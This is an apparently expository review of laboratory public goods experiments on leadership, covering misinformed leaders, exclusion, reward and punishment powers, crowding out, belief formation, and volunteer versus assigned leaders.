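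Leaders can also be wrong, as in an experiment by Boulu-Reshef and Rapoport where nobody knew for certain whether a project would succeed. Each participant in turn received a private hint, publicly predicted the outcome and publicly chose a contribution. Contributions were lost if the project failed and multiplied if it succeeded, by 3 in some sessions and by 1.5 in others.

Followers gave more when the first mover had given more. This alone is weak evidence that leaders influenced followers, because all the hints depended on whether the same project would succeed, so the two would often have agreed anyway. Stronger evidence comes from cases in which the first mover had received a wrong hint. The followers' own hints would usually have contradicted the leader's, but most misinformed leaders still misled them. Boulu-Reshef and Rapoport found no sign that participants made false predictions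 to attract contributions, so the leaders appear to have been sincere. Having a misleading leader reduced the gains from contributing about twice as much as halving the project's return did.

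## Leaders who can exclude, punish or reward followers

In most of the experiments so far, leaders could do nothing about a follower who ignored their example. Managers, team captains and military officers can usually hand out bonuses, assign unpleasant work or throw people out. Experimenters have given leaders similar powers in the public goods game to test whether groups then cooperate more and whether the leader's example still matters.

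### Excluding a follower for one round

*Leading by example with and without exclusion power in voluntary contribution experiments* (Güth, Levati and colleagues, 2006) compared groups without a leader, groups whose leader could only set an example, and groups whose leader could also exclude a follower. Each group had four members, with 25 tokens each and q = 0.4, and stayed together for 24 rounds. A leader with exclusion power contributed first, saw what the followers gave, and could then exclude one of them from the next round. The excluded follower still received 25 tokens in that round but earned nothing from the project, and rejoined the group a round later.

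Groups gave more with a leader who could only set an example than with no leader, and they gave the most when the leader could exclude followers. Giving did not differ significantly between groups with a fixed leader and groups where the role rotated. However, Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2009) note in *Motivating Teammates* that when leaders could exclude, groups gave less if the role rotated, and that fixed leaders used the power less often.

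*The dos and don'ts of leadership in sequential public goods experiments* (Rivas and Sutter, 2008) took the leaderless control and the fixed leaders with exclusion power from this experiment and added four treatments with the same group size, endowment and q. In one of them, the leader could reward followers. The other three had volunteer leaders, leaders appointed by the experimenters, and leaders who contributed after everybody else. In all, 384 students in Jena took part.

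A leader with reward power could give one follower 10 tokens at the end of each round. The leader and the two other followers each paid 2 tokens for this, so every reward added 4 tokens to the group's total earnings.

| | Leaderless control | Leader with rewards | Leader with exclusion power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 14 | 19 | 14 |
| Average tokens given, rounds 1–16 | 10.0 | 14.2 | 20.8 |
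| Average tokens given, rounds 17–24 | 5.0 | 8.7 | 16.8 |
| Groups that kept the leader at the first vote | – | 26% | 57% |
| Groups that kept the leader at the second vote | – | 47% | 64% |

During the first 16 rounds, giving declined in the control groups and the groups with rewards but stayed high in the groups with exclusion. The gain from exclusion is large and highly significant, while the gain from a leader with rewards is only weakly significant. The groups with rewards also didn't give significantly more than the groups in the earlier experiment whose leaders had no powers. The exclusion result rests on 14 groups, and because Rivas and Sutter reused the control and exclusion data, their figures aren't an independent replication of it.

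### How the threat works

Even a follower who is certain to be excluded for free riding does no worse than by contributing, and any chance of escaping exclusion makes free riding profitable. If everybody else in the group gives everything, a free rider earns 55 tokens instead of 40, then 25 in the next round if the leader excludes them. The total of 80 is the same as they would have earned by giving everything in both rounds. The two totals are also equal if the members all give some smaller amount.

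Followers gave much more than this calculation suggests. Some may have disliked being expelled, whatever it cost them, or worried that others would give less if they saw someone free riding. The leader's power to exclude may also have reassured conditional cooperators that others would contribute.

Leaders seldom had to carry out the threat of exclusion. An excluded member drops out of the data for a round, and the number of missing observations in Rivas and Sutter's regressions implies 27 exclusions in 210 opportunities, or about one in eight. Giving was already high in the early rounds, so groups didn't need a series of exclusions to reach that level.

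The threat of exclusion is believable because even a selfish leader loses nothing by expelling a member who gives nothing. If the other three members give everything, each of them earns 30 tokens whether the free rider stays or is expelled. Expelling someone who would have given everything, however, lowers the other members' earnings from 40 to 30 tokens each.

By a rough estimate from the average contributions, the exclusion groups kept most of their gain in earnings over the control groups, even though excluding members reduced it. Members of the control groups earned about 31 tokens a round. With an average contribution of 20.8 and nobody missing, members of the exclusion groups would have earned about 37.5. The 27 exclusions reduced this to about 36.4, assuming the remaining members gave as much as usual while somebody was missing.

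Leaders were more likely to exclude a follower the further that follower's contribution fell below their own. In a few cases low contributors excluded high contributors, which experimenters call antisocial punishment. After returning, excluded members gave an estimated 2.0 tokens more than otherwise similar members, a weakly significant difference.

Followers who had just received a reward gave 4.4 tokens more than others, but this is weak evidence that rewards motivate people better than exclusion does, because leaders mostly rewarded followers who were already giving a lot. Rivas and Sutter's estimate adjusts for how much the group gave in the previous round, but not for how much the rewarded follower gave, so part of the 4.4 tokens probably reflects generous people staying generous. By contrast, leaders mostly excluded people who had given little, so if these people came back giving more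 than the others, their own contributions had probably risen by more than 2 tokens.

Leaders also gave fewer rewards as the game went on, while they excluded people about as often late as early. Rivas and Sutter think this is one reason giving declined when leaders could reward people. A leader has to keep paying rewards to people who cooperate, whereas the threat of exclusion costs nothing while everybody cooperates.

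### Why groups vote against a leader

Before rounds 17 and 21, each group voted on whether to keep its leader for the next four rounds. All four members, including the leader, had to agree. Otherwise, everybody contributed at the same time and nobody could exclude or reward anyone.

Approval rates were low even though groups with leaders had earned more, partly because approval had to be unanimous. If members voted independently, 57 percent of groups would reach unanimity when about 87 percent of members voted yes, and 26 percent would when about 72 percent did. The true shares of yes votes could be somewhat lower, because members of the same group had been through the same 16 rounds and probably tended to vote alike. But most members probably wanted a leader even in the treatment with rewards, where three quarters of the groups lost theirs at the first vote.

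The groups that refused a leader had generally given the least in the first 16 rounds. Members were more likely to vote for a leader if the others in their group had given more. After controlling for this, Rivas and Sutter found no significant difference between the votes of leaders and followers, or between votes on exclusion power and votes on rewards. So the members who voted no don't seem to have objected to exclusion in particular. They had seen leadership fail in their own group and couldn't know how well it worked in others. Some may also have vetoed the leader because they planned to free ride, but the voting data aren't enough to tell them apart from the disappointed cooperators.

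In both treatments, support was higher at the second vote, perhaps because the four rounds without a leader between the votes had gone badly. The groups that kept their leaders gave the most in the final rounds, but they had also been the most cooperative before, so we can't credit the whole difference to the leaders. Güth and colleagues held votes on leaders with and without exclusion power, and found that only a minority of groups managed to elect one.

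### Power without an example

A leader can also have power without going first. The owner of a small firm, for instance, decides everyone's pay after seeing who has worked. *Hierarchy, Opportunism in Teams* (van der Heijden, Potters and Sefton, 2008) studied this kind of leader in 20 groups of four that played 15 rounds. All members, including the leader, decided at the same time whether to work. Working cost 120 points, and the group produced 60 points times the square of the number of workers, so one worker produced 60 and four produced 960.

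Ten of the groups split the output equally. If everybody worked, each member earned 240, but a member who shirked while the other three worked earned 255. In the other ten groups, the leader saw who had worked and divided the output however they liked. A selfish leader would keep all of it, and followers who foresaw this would not work.

Most leaders didn't behave that way. When a leader divided the output, an average of 3.0 of the four members worked, compared with 1.8 under equal sharing, and groups earned 83 percent of the maximum instead of 61 percent. Successful leaders usually gave each worker an equal share and shirkers nothing. A lone shirker then earned 120, while the three workers earned 180 each.

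These leaders also avoided the leader's curse. They earned 239 points a round, and the other members of their groups earned 186. Members of the groups with equal sharing earned 146.

A leader with this power can also take everything. Eight of the ten leaders rewarded people for working, but six of those eight seized the whole output in some round before the end. Apparently they had been fair earlier to keep the others working. Van der Heijden and colleagues contrast their experiment with one by Vyrastekova and van Soest, in which overuse of a shared resource fell substantially when a "police officer" could fine only the people who took too much, and kept the fines.

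Gürerk and colleagues also had leaders contribute at the same time as everyone else, but let them choose between rewarding and punishing teammates. They put 120 students in Erfurt into groups of six, and each leader made this choice before each of three ten-round phases. Leaders received 20 extra tokens a round and could keep any they didn't spend. Each token they spent raised or lowered a teammate's earnings by 3.

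Nineteen of the 20 leaders began with rewards, but by the last phase nine were using punishments. Leaders seem to have switched in response to free riding. In groups whose leaders switched after the first phase, teammates had given nothing 17 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent in groups whose leaders stayed with rewards.

In the 12 groups that went from rewards to punishments, average giving rose from 9.0 to 11.1 tokens, a weakly significant increase. In the groups that used rewards throughout, it fell from 10.6 in the second phase to 8.6 in the third. These comparisons are less reliable than they would be with randomly assigned powers, because leaders switched when they saw a problem and some of those groups might have recovered anyway.

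The leaders' initial preference for rewards made some sense. Teammates earned more under rewards because each token the leader spent gave them three tokens. Leaders themselves, however, earned slightly more under punishments.

### Separating the example from the power

*Can Leading by Example Alone Improve Cooperation?* (Zhang, Elvis and colleagues, 2024) compared leaders who had no powers, leaders who could reward followers and leaders who could punish them. Groups of four played 32 rounds with 20 tokens each and q = 0.4, and a computer picked a new leader at random every round. Leaders with the power to reward could spend one token of their own earnings to add 3 to a follower's earnings, and leaders with the power to punish could spend one to take 3 away.

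| | Leaderless control | Leader without powers | Leader with rewards | Leader with punishments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens given | 4.7 | 7.6 | 12.8 | 14.4 |
| Leader gives | – | 11.9 | 15.1 | 15.6 |
| Each follower gives | – | 6.2 | 12.1 | 13.9 |
| Leader earns | 22.8 (every member) | 20.3 | 21.0 | 25.5 |
| Each follower earns | 22.8 (every member) | 26.0 | 32.9 | 27.2 |

A leader without powers raised average giving by 2.9 tokens. Rewards added another 5.2 and punishments another 6.8. Leaders who could punish were the only ones who earned more than members of the leaderless groups. They spent just under 2 tokens a round on punishments, whereas leaders with rewards spent about 4.5. Averaged over all four members, however, earnings were higher with rewards (29.9 tokens) than with punishments (26.8), because a token spent on rewards increases the group's total earnings by 2 and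 a token spent on punishments reduces them by 4.

The example adds 2.9 tokens on its own, but it may add nothing once the leader can punish or reward. We therefore can't conclude that about a third of the total gain comes from the example and the rest from the power. To separate the two effects, an experimenter also needs groups in which people have the power but nobody goes first.

Gürerk, Lauer and Scheuermann (2018), in *Leadership with Individual Rewards and Punishments*, assigned 288 students in Aachen to six treatments, with 12 groups of four in each. The students played 20 rounds with 20 tokens and q = 0.4. Groups in three treatments had a leader who contributed first, and groups in the other three had no leader. Within each set of three, one treatment allowed rewards, one allowed punishments and one allowed neither. Leaders received 20 extra tokens a round to spend on rewards or punishments,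 while each member of a leaderless group received 5. The table shows the groups' average contributions.

| | No powers | Rewards | Punishments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leader | 11.3 | 15.9 | 16.9 |
| Leader goes first | 9.8 | 14.5 | 13.8 |

Rewards and punishments both raised giving significantly in the leaderless groups. Average giving was lower with a leader in all three comparisons, although none of the differences is significant. Gürerk and colleagues conclude that giving in their experiment depended on the powers to reward and punish rather than on the leader's example.

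That conclusion is a little too strong. Contributions varied so much from group to group that the experiment could easily have missed a true gain of 2 tokens. Eisenkopf and Kölpin's meta-analysis found that having a leader raised contributions and that the effect lasted. The Aachen result fits a small effect of the example better than it fits no effect.

The two rows also differ in both whether someone goes first and who holds the power. A leader goes first and holds all the power, while in groups without a leader nobody goes first and all four members share it. If concentrating the power in one person did harm, that could hide a benefit from the leader's example. Earlier experiments make this less likely. Gürerk and colleagues review several in which everybody contributes at the same time, and letting one member punish generally worked about as well as letting all members punish.

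In one of those experiments, Grieco and co-authors found that a randomly chosen punisher did no better than letting everyone punish, but that contributions were significantly higher when the power to punish went to whoever had contributed the most in that round. This suggests that setting an example and having the power to punish might work together, perhaps because followers accept punishment more readily from somebody who has given a lot.

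Followers in Aachen also responded more strongly to a leader's punishment. Each token a leader spent on punishing a follower raised that follower's next contribution by about 1.2 tokens, compared with 0.35 when an ordinary member did so. Leaders rarely punished anyone who had given more than they had (3 percent of their punishments, against 13 percent of ordinary members'). Gürerk and colleagues suggest that leaders have more authority because they take the risk of contributing first. But followers also could not retaliate against a leader, which could explain why leaders had less reason to punish people who had given more.

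Rewards, by contrast, didn't significantly change what the recipient gave next. Gürerk and colleagues measured the change in each person's own contribution, so their result supports the suspicion that Rivas and Sutter's 4.4 tokens mostly reflect who received the rewards. Groups with rewards still gave more than groups without, so the possibility of earning a reward seems to have raised giving.

Giving leaders power also weakened the link between their contributions and their followers'. The average correlation was 0.75 when leaders had no powers, 0.50 when they could punish and 0.21 when they could reward. Leaders who could reward followers contributed less than their followers did, 13.1 tokens compared with 15.0. Apparently they could get others to contribute by paying them and no longer needed to set a good example.

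Exclusion might work differently, because the Jena leaders tended to exclude followers who contributed less than the leader. A follower could therefore use the leader's contribution to judge how much was enough to stay in the group. A high first contribution would then be useful because the leader could enforce it. To test this, an experimenter could compare the leaders in the exclusion experiment with leaders who have the same power but contribute at the same time as everyone else. None of these experiments includes that treatment, so they don't show how much of the gain from 10.0 to 20.8 tokens came from the leader's example and how much from the threat of exclusion.

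## Followers who give less than the leader, and leaders who withdraw

A generous leader usually gives more than the followers do, for one of two reasons. The leader's contribution may make further contributions less valuable, so followers see little point in adding to it. Or another token may be worth as much as before, but followers choose to match only part of what the leader gave. The difference matters to a leader who is thinking of giving more, because a larger contribution makes followers give less in the first case and more in the second, though their increase is smaller than the leader's.

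### When the leader's contribution replaces the follower's

In the standard public goods game, the last token contributed to the project pays as much as the first. In many real projects, later contributions add less. Once one household has put up a lamp on a dark street, a second lamp is worth less to everybody. When one person's contribution leads another to contribute less, it is called crowding out. In 1994 the economist Hal Varian showed that letting one person contribute first to such projects can reduce the total contributed.

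Suppose two players each keep the money they don't contribute to a project and also receive a × ln(G), where G is their combined contributions and ln is the natural logarithm. Each extra unit contributed is then worth less than the one before. Let a be 10 for the leader and 8 for the follower, so the leader values the project somewhat more. Contributing slightly more brings a player a/G per unit and costs 1 per unit, so a selfish player would contribute only until the total reached their own a, which is 10 for the leader and 8 for the follower.

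If the leader and follower choose at the same time, the leader gives 10 and the follower gives nothing, because the leader's 10 is already more than the follower would pay for. If the leader goes first, the leader can give nothing, and the follower then gives 8 because the project has no other funding.

| | Leader gives | Follower gives | Total | Leader's payoff above starting money | Follower's payoff above starting money |
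|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose at once | 10 | 0 | 10 | 13.0 | 18.4 |
| Leader goes first | 0 | 8 | 8 | 20.8 | 8.6 |

The two players together would do best with a total of 18, so both outcomes fall well short, and the shortfall is larger when one player goes first. If the leader set a modest example by giving 3, the follower would give 5, and the total would still be 8. The follower gives one unit less for each unit the leader gives, so the matching rate, as the term is used for the standard game, is minus one.

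The leader can raise the total only by giving more than 8 and paying for everything alone. A selfish leader would do this only if their a were more than about 2.7 times the follower's, or above 21.7 in this example. If the player with the lower a went first, that player would give nothing and the other would give 10, as in the simultaneous game. So the total falls only when the player who cares more about the project goes first.

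Andreoni, Brown and Vesterlund (2002), in *What Makes an Allocation Fair?*, tested this with University of Wisconsin students, who played 14 rounds in randomly changing pairs, with 42 students in each version of the game. Acting alone, the first player in each pair would have wanted a total of 9 units, and the second a total of 8. A selfish pair should therefore reach 9 when both choose simultaneously, with the first player contributing everything, and 8 when the first player chooses first, with the second contributing everything.

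The average total contribution was 8.55 units when the players chose at the same time and 7.15 when one went first, a drop the theory had predicted. The theory also predicted that the first mover would give 0 and the second 8, but first movers gave 3.1 units on average and second movers 4.0. Even in the last five rounds, only 17 percent of pairs matched the prediction.

Second movers were partly responsible for this, because many were willing to lose money to stop a leader from free riding on them, but few would pay anything to reward a generous one. When a first mover gave nothing, 31 percent of second movers also gave nothing. Both players then earned nothing that round, although the second mover could have made 35 cents by giving 8 units. The 24 times a first mover gave 8 units or more, second movers added 1.5 units on average, and the median was zero.

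The predicted difference in the total was only one unit, which is hard to detect, and the observed difference shrank to 0.6 units over the last five rounds. Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues (2009), in *Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods*, therefore made the two players less alike. The predicted total then fell from 15 tokens to 6 when the player who valued the project more went first. The actual total fell from 14.3 to 10.2, and the difference lasted to the end of the 15 rounds. Again, first movers did not get the predicted advantage.

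In another version, one player valued the project so much more than the other that this player should supply all 15 tokens even when going first. Most pairs came close to that outcome, with the leader supplying nearly everything and the follower adding little or nothing, so the leader earned less. In the other three versions with a first mover, second movers gave more than was in their own interest in 26 to 31 percent of games. This became less common as they gained experience, while punishment became more common.

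### Partial matching when every token counts the same

Crowding out of this kind can't explain why followers give less than the leader in the standard game, because a follower's token returns q to every player no matter how much the leader gave. To find out what followers respond to, Gächter and Renner asked them what they expected of each other in *Leaders as Role Models for the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* (2014). The study appeared in a journal in 2018 as *Leaders as role models and 'belief managers' in social dilemmas*.

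Ninety-six students in Erfurt played ten rounds in fixed groups of four, with 20 tokens each and q = 0.4. In 12 of the 24 groups, a randomly chosen member contributed first. The instructions never used the word "leader," so the role carried no suggestion that others ought to follow. In every round, the leader estimated how much the three followers would give on average. Each follower saw the leader's contribution and then estimated what the other two followers would give. An estimate within half a token of the truth earned 20 money units. A less accurate estimate earned 10 money units divided by the error in tokens.

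The leaders' first contributions ranged from 5 to 20 tokens. The more a leader gave, the more followers gave and the more they expected each other to give. This was still true in the tenth round, when followers had nothing to gain from encouraging the leader to keep cooperating.

Yet groups with a leader gave 9.6 tokens on average, compared with 10.2 in the leaderless control, and the difference is far from significant. Followers gave 1.6 tokens less than their leader. Together with the group average, this implies that leaders gave about 10.9 tokens and followers about 9.2.

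Leaders in Erfurt strongly influenced followers without raising average giving, because a leader who gives 5 tokens pulls followers down just as one who gives 15 pulls them up. The average leader there gave only about 0.6 tokens more than the average member of a leaderless group, so even perfect matching would have added little. Yu and Kocher list six experiments, including the Erfurt one, in which the leader had a weak or non-significant effect on average giving. They add that almost all studies find that followers give more when leaders do.

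Gächter and Renner also compared people who had the same expectations of what others would give. These people gave about the same amount whether or not their group had a leader. This suggests that a leader's example changes what followers expect others to give, rather than making followers more generous at a given level of expectation.

That conclusion may go a little too far. Followers may first decide to copy the leader and then assume that the others will do the same, in which case the expectation would not have caused the decision. The statistical model of followers' contributions also omits the leader's contribution, so it can't separate direct imitation from the effect of expectations.

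### Why a bad start is expensive to repair

From the second round on, followers could also go by what the other followers had done. Gächter and Renner estimate that followers expected 0.37 tokens more from each other when the leader gave one token more, and 0.52 tokens more when the other followers had given one token more in the previous round. A follower's estimate rose by only 0.09 tokens when their own previous estimate was one token higher.

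Because of these weights, a group's past contributions keep influencing its later ones, an effect Gächter and Renner call path dependence. If the followers gave little last time, each expects the others to give little again and holds back, and a generous leader only partly changes those expectations. Gächter and Renner suggest this is why corporate cultures are hard to change and tax evasion and corruption are hard to fight.

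We can use their estimates to calculate roughly what it would cost the leader to repair a bad start. Suppose everybody gave 5 tokens last round and expected the others to give 5, and the leader now gives all 20. The followers then expect about 10.5 from each other, and each gives about 7.8. The leader earns 17.4 tokens that round, but would have earned 22.1 by giving 5 again.

If the leader keeps giving 20, the followers' contributions rise to about 10 in the next round and almost 14 in the fifth. From the third round on, the leader earns more per round than a leader who had stayed at 5, but doesn't make up the earlier losses until the fifth. So a persistent leader could raise a group's contributions, provided enough rounds remained. In a ten-round game, a leader who started in round seven would not recover the losses.

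This calculation is probably too optimistic. The leaders in fixed groups were also reacting to their followers, so some of the apparent influence of leaders on followers may have been the influence of followers on leaders. Followers who had watched a leader give 5 tokens might also doubt that a sudden jump to 20 would last.

Path dependence also occurs in groups without a leader. Their average giving in the first round predicted giving in the remaining nine at least as well as it did in groups with a leader, and perhaps better. But a leader can strongly influence the starting point, which otherwise depends on what members happen to expect of strangers.

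### Does leading cost the leader?

Gächter and Renner call the leaders in their experiment "suckers" and their position the "leader's curse". The phrase can mean that leaders earn less than their followers, or that they earn less than they would in a group with no leader. Researchers don't always distinguish these two claims.

Leaders who give more than their followers earn less than them, by exactly the difference in contributions. In Erfurt, that difference was 1.6 tokens a round. How leaders' earnings compare with those in leaderless groups depends on how much leaders gain from their followers' response.

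Three sets of averages show how much the answer can vary. All the figures below are for groups of four with 20 tokens each and q = 0.4. The Erfurt figures are calculated from the average contributions there and the payoff rule. The second row applies the average contributions in Eisenkopf and Kölpin's pooled data to this game, although their studies differed in group size and returns. The third row gives the earnings from Zhang and colleagues' experiment, for leaders who could not reward or punish.

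| | Leader earns | Each follower earns | Member of a leaderless group earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gächter and Renner | 24.6 | 26.2 | 26.1 |
| Pooled averages, applied to this game | 24.3 | 26.7 | 24.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 20.3 | 26.0 | 22.8 |

In each row the leader earns less than the followers. The leader also earns less than a member of a leaderless group, by 2.5 tokens in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, 1.5 in Erfurt and almost nothing in the pooled averages. About 1 token of the Erfurt difference arises because the 12 groups with a leader gave slightly less in total than the 12 without, which could easily be due to chance.

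Eisenkopf and Kölpin treat it as established that followers give less than leaders, but say only that leaders "may" earn less than they would in a group without a leader. Leaders can also earn more, as those with private information did in the experiment by Potters and colleagues.

Rotating the role can also spread the cost of leading. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, where the role rotated at random, a player could expect to lead a quarter of the time and earn about 24.6 tokens a round, compared with 22.8 in a leaderless group. Each turn as leader costs something, but everybody gains over the whole game, whereas a permanent leader bears the cost every round. Rotation may have a drawback, however, since Eisenkopf and Kölpin found that groups gave less when the leader changed between rounds.

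### Do leaders stop giving?

If leaders gave up when their followers fell short, partial matching would wear cooperation down much as it does in a group without a leader. In the pooled data, followers gave about 80 percent as much as leaders. At that rate, a leader who gave 20 tokens in the first round and then copied what the followers had given in the previous round would give 16 tokens in the second round and about 13 in the third.

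| Round | Leader gives | Each follower gives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 16.0 |
| 2 | 16.0 | 12.8 |
| 3 | 12.8 | 10.2 |
| 4 | 10.2 | 8.2 |
| 5 | 8.2 | 6.6 |

Gächter and Renner found that leaders in their Erfurt experiment gave less as the game went on, and they attribute this to the unpleasant feeling of being exploited. But contributions also fell in the groups that had no leader to exploit. Leaders gave as much as they expected their followers to give, and towards the end they gave more. A leader who wanted to stop being exploited would have given less than that. It seems likelier that the leaders were conditional cooperators who gave less mainly because they expected their followers to give less.

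Eisenkopf and Kölpin's larger sample, which covers 14 experiments with 248 groups, gives little support to the idea that leaders withdraw faster than their followers. If leaders copied their followers' last contribution, the gap between the two would shrink from 4 tokens in the first round to 1.6 in the fifth. In the sample, the gap showed no significant change over time. Contributions also fell much more slowly than in the example, by less than one percentage point of the endowment per round. Leaders reduced their contributions roughly in step with their followers, and most kept giving more than their followers did.

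Why would anyone carry on in that position? Earning less than the followers doesn't mean that a leader would gain by stopping. Eisenkopf and Kölpin show this with Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequality aversion. Suppose each member gives everything or nothing, free riders never give, and all the other followers copy the leader. Let x be the share of free riders among the followers and α the leader's dislike of being behind. With four players and q = 0.4, a leader who keeps the whole endowment gets a payoff of 1, counting the endowment as 1. A leader who gives it gets

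0.4 + 1.2(1 − x) − αx.

The first term is the return on the leader's own contribution, the second is the return on the contributions of the followers who copy it, and the third is the discomfort of earning less than the free riders. Giving is the better choice if

x < 0.6 / (1.2 + α).

For a leader who cares only about money (α = 0), this is the break-even point of one half. The free riders will earn more than the leader, but if the leader stopped contributing, the others would stop too and the leader would earn less.

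Leaders who dislike earning less than their followers tolerate fewer free riders. With α = 0.8, the limit drops from 50 percent to 30 percent, about the share of free riders that Fischbacher and colleagues found in Zurich. If many leaders felt this strongly, learning that slightly more followers free ride than they expected would be enough to make them quit.

Teyssier (2012), in *Inequity and risk aversion in sequential public good games*, studied a two-player game in which the first mover gave up to 10 tokens and the second mover could either match the amount exactly or give nothing. Each token given returned 0.8 tokens to each player, so a selfish, risk-neutral first mover should have given everything if the chance of a match was above one quarter. Teyssier used separate tasks to measure how much each person disliked risk, having less than others and having more than others, and also asked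 what they expected others to do.

First movers gave more if they expected others to match them and less if they disliked risk. Their dislike of being behind had no significant effect. Second movers who disliked being ahead were more likely to match. The experiment compares different people rather than following one leader through repeated disappointments, so it can't rule out that resentment builds up over time. But the results fit the evidence from Erfurt, where leaders' contributions followed their expectations.

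A leader who gives according to what they expect from followers can still end up giving less over time, because each round in which the followers fall short is a reason to expect less in the next. The leaders with exclusion power in Jena could respond by removing a follower who gave too little. A leader who can only set an example must either give less, which also lowers the followers' expectations of each other, or keep giving and hope that they catch up.

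## Volunteering to lead compared with being assigned to lead

In most of the experiments so far, the experimenters decided who went first. Outside the laboratory, people can often choose whether to lead. Since leaders usually earn less than their followers, those who volunteer may be unusually generous or optimistic. Followers may also respond differently to a leader who volunteered.

### Giving new groups the same sequence of leaders

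Rivas and Sutter tested whether volunteering matters in their Jena experiment, which put people in groups of four and gave each member 25 tokens. In the voluntary treatment, any member could become the leader by contributing within the first 60 seconds of a round. The other three saw that contribution before choosing their own. If nobody volunteered, all four contributed at the same time.

In the imposed treatment, each new group had to follow the sequence of leaders from a matching voluntary group. If member 2 had led the voluntary group in the first two rounds and member 4 in the third, the same member numbers had to lead the new group in those rounds. In another treatment, the leader contributed after everybody else.

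| | Leaderless control | Volunteer goes first | Same sequence imposed | Leader goes last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 14 | 17 | 14 | 18 |
| Average tokens given, rounds 1–16 | 10.0 | 15.7 | 8.7 | 10.9 |
| Average tokens given, rounds 17–24 | 5.0 | 11.0 | 4.1 | 7.9 |

The voluntary and imposed groups had the same sequence of leaders, so the difference of 7 tokens cannot come from how often a group had a leader or how the role passed between members. Moving in sequence was not enough by itself to raise contributions, since groups whose leader went last gave about as much as the control groups.

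Rivas and Sutter estimate the gain over the control groups at 4.9 tokens, with a margin of error of about 4.6, so it is statistically significant but imprecise. The imposed groups did not differ significantly from the control groups.

The estimates imply that volunteers gave about 18 tokens and their followers 15, while assigned leaders gave about 12 and their followers 8. Volunteering raised contributions from both leaders and followers, but followers fell short of their leader by a similar amount in both treatments.

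There are two likely reasons why followers give more when the leader volunteers. Volunteers may be more generous than assigned leaders, and followers may simply be responding to the larger contributions. Or followers may give more because the leader chose to take the risk. *Who are the Voluntary Leaders?* (Préget, Nguyen-Van and Willinger, 2012) points out that we can't separate these explanations without knowing how cooperative the leaders were to begin with.

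A rough calculation suggests that leaders' larger contributions explain a good part of the difference in what followers gave. Volunteers gave about 6 tokens more than imposed leaders. If followers give 0.7 tokens more for each extra token from the leader, the average rate Eisenkopf and Kölpin found, each would give about 4 tokens more. The actual difference was 7. The other 3 tokens could be a response to volunteering itself, or could come from cooperation building up over time, because the groups stayed together.

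The imposed sequence also could not reproduce how volunteers chose when to lead. A volunteer might lead after a disappointing round to get the group cooperating again, but the matching member of the imposed group had to lead in the same round as the volunteer, whatever had just happened in their own group.

Assigned leaders can raise giving even without any powers, as they did in the experiment by Güth and colleagues, which had the same control groups. Yu and Kocher studied groups whose members benefited unequally from the project. They found that self-selected and imposed leaders both had only small effects on giving, with no significant difference between the two.

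### Agreeing to let the other player see

In *After You*, Potters and colleagues let players help choose the order of moves in their two-player game, where only one player learns the multiplier m. Before the informed player learned m, both players voted on whether the uninformed player would see the informed player's choice. If either voted no, the choice stayed hidden.

Both players stood to gain from a visible choice. Of 432 votes by pairs, 81 percent led to a visible choice. Uninformed players voted for it 99 percent of the time and informed players 82 percent of the time. Informed players who did not always vote for it in the last nine rounds had done slightly worse as leaders in the first nine. Partners had copied 79 percent of their contributions, compared with 87 percent for informed players who always voted for it.

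Potters and colleagues compared these pairs with two treatments where the experimenters set the order. Pairs that had agreed to a visible choice gave an average of 1.15 tokens, not significantly more than the 1.09 given when the experimenters made the choice visible. When the vote failed, pairs gave 0.46 tokens, significantly less than the 0.71 given when the experimenters hid the choice.

Part of that shortfall came from informed players at m = 1.5, when giving benefits the giver as well as the partner. After a failed vote, they gave only 69 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent when the experimenters had hidden the choice. Potters and colleagues suggest that the players who voted no were less willing to help their partner because they had had worse experiences as leaders. Uninformed players also gave less after a failed vote, perhaps because they cared less about a partner who had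 refused to go first openly.

Pairs who voted gave an average of 1.02 tokens across successful and failed votes, so imposing a visible choice worked slightly better than letting the players decide. This differs sharply from the Jena result, probably because leading was profitable in this game, which meant that agreeing to go first didn't show much generosity.

### Who volunteers

*To lead or not to lead* (Haigner and Wakolbinger, 2010) found, as Rivas and Sutter did, that groups with voluntary leaders did better than groups with involuntary ones. Haigner and Wakolbinger offered the role to one randomly chosen member of each group, and only 5 of 18 accepted, so the result rests on very few volunteers. Cooperation did not suffer when the chosen member preferred to contribute last.

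If 5 in 18 people are willing to lead, a group of four will contain at least one of them about 73 percent of the time. Most groups can therefore have a willing leader even if most people would rather follow.

Arbak and Villeval (2013), in *Voluntary leadership*, studied why people volunteer to lead. They had 141 students in Lyon play 30 rounds in groups of three, with 20 tokens each and q = 0.5. The groups changed every round. Members willing to lead stated how much they would give, and if several volunteered, the computer chose one at random. The rejected volunteers became followers and could change their contribution after seeing what the leader gave. The other members never learned what a rejected volunteer had offered.

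About a quarter of participants volunteered in any given round. The share fell from a third in the first ten rounds to about a fifth in the last ten. Arbak and Villeval see three motives:

- **Influence.** People were more likely to volunteer again if their followers had just given a lot. They were less likely to volunteer when they knew that both other members had given little to charity before the game.
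- **Generosity.** Frequent volunteers gave about twice as much to charity as people who rarely volunteered. This was also true in sessions where the others would not find out about the donation.
- **Image.** Some rejected volunteers, mostly men, cut their contributions sharply. Arbak and Villeval think these people had wanted others to see them as generous leaders.

The evidence for image is the weakest of the three. A selfish player who volunteers to influence others would also give less after losing the role, because a follower's contribution can't influence anybody in that round. Everyone's contributions appeared on the screen at the end of the round, so others could still see when a rejected volunteer gave little.

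Volunteers who were not chosen to lead still gave much more than the other followers, 10.2 tokens compared with 2.9. Many volunteers are evidently more cooperative than other people even when they are not leading.

### Do conditional cooperators volunteer?

Conditional cooperators have a reason not to volunteer to lead, because a follower can see what the leader gives before deciding how much to give. But they may also expect others to respond to a good example as they would.

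Préget and colleagues tested which tendency is stronger with 40 students in Montpellier. Each student first filled in a contribution table like the one Fischbacher and colleagues used in Zurich. Based on their answers, 15 were classed as conditional cooperators and 9 as free riders. The students then played 20 rounds in fixed groups of four, with 20 tokens each and q = 0.5. As in Jena, anybody could lead by contributing within 60 seconds.

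Conditional cooperators led in 32 percent of rounds and free riders in 16 percent. If all students had been equally likely to lead, each would have led in about 24 percent. The comparison slightly favors people who decide fast, because only the first to contribute became the leader. In the published version, Préget and colleagues (2016) report that speed was not related to a student's type.

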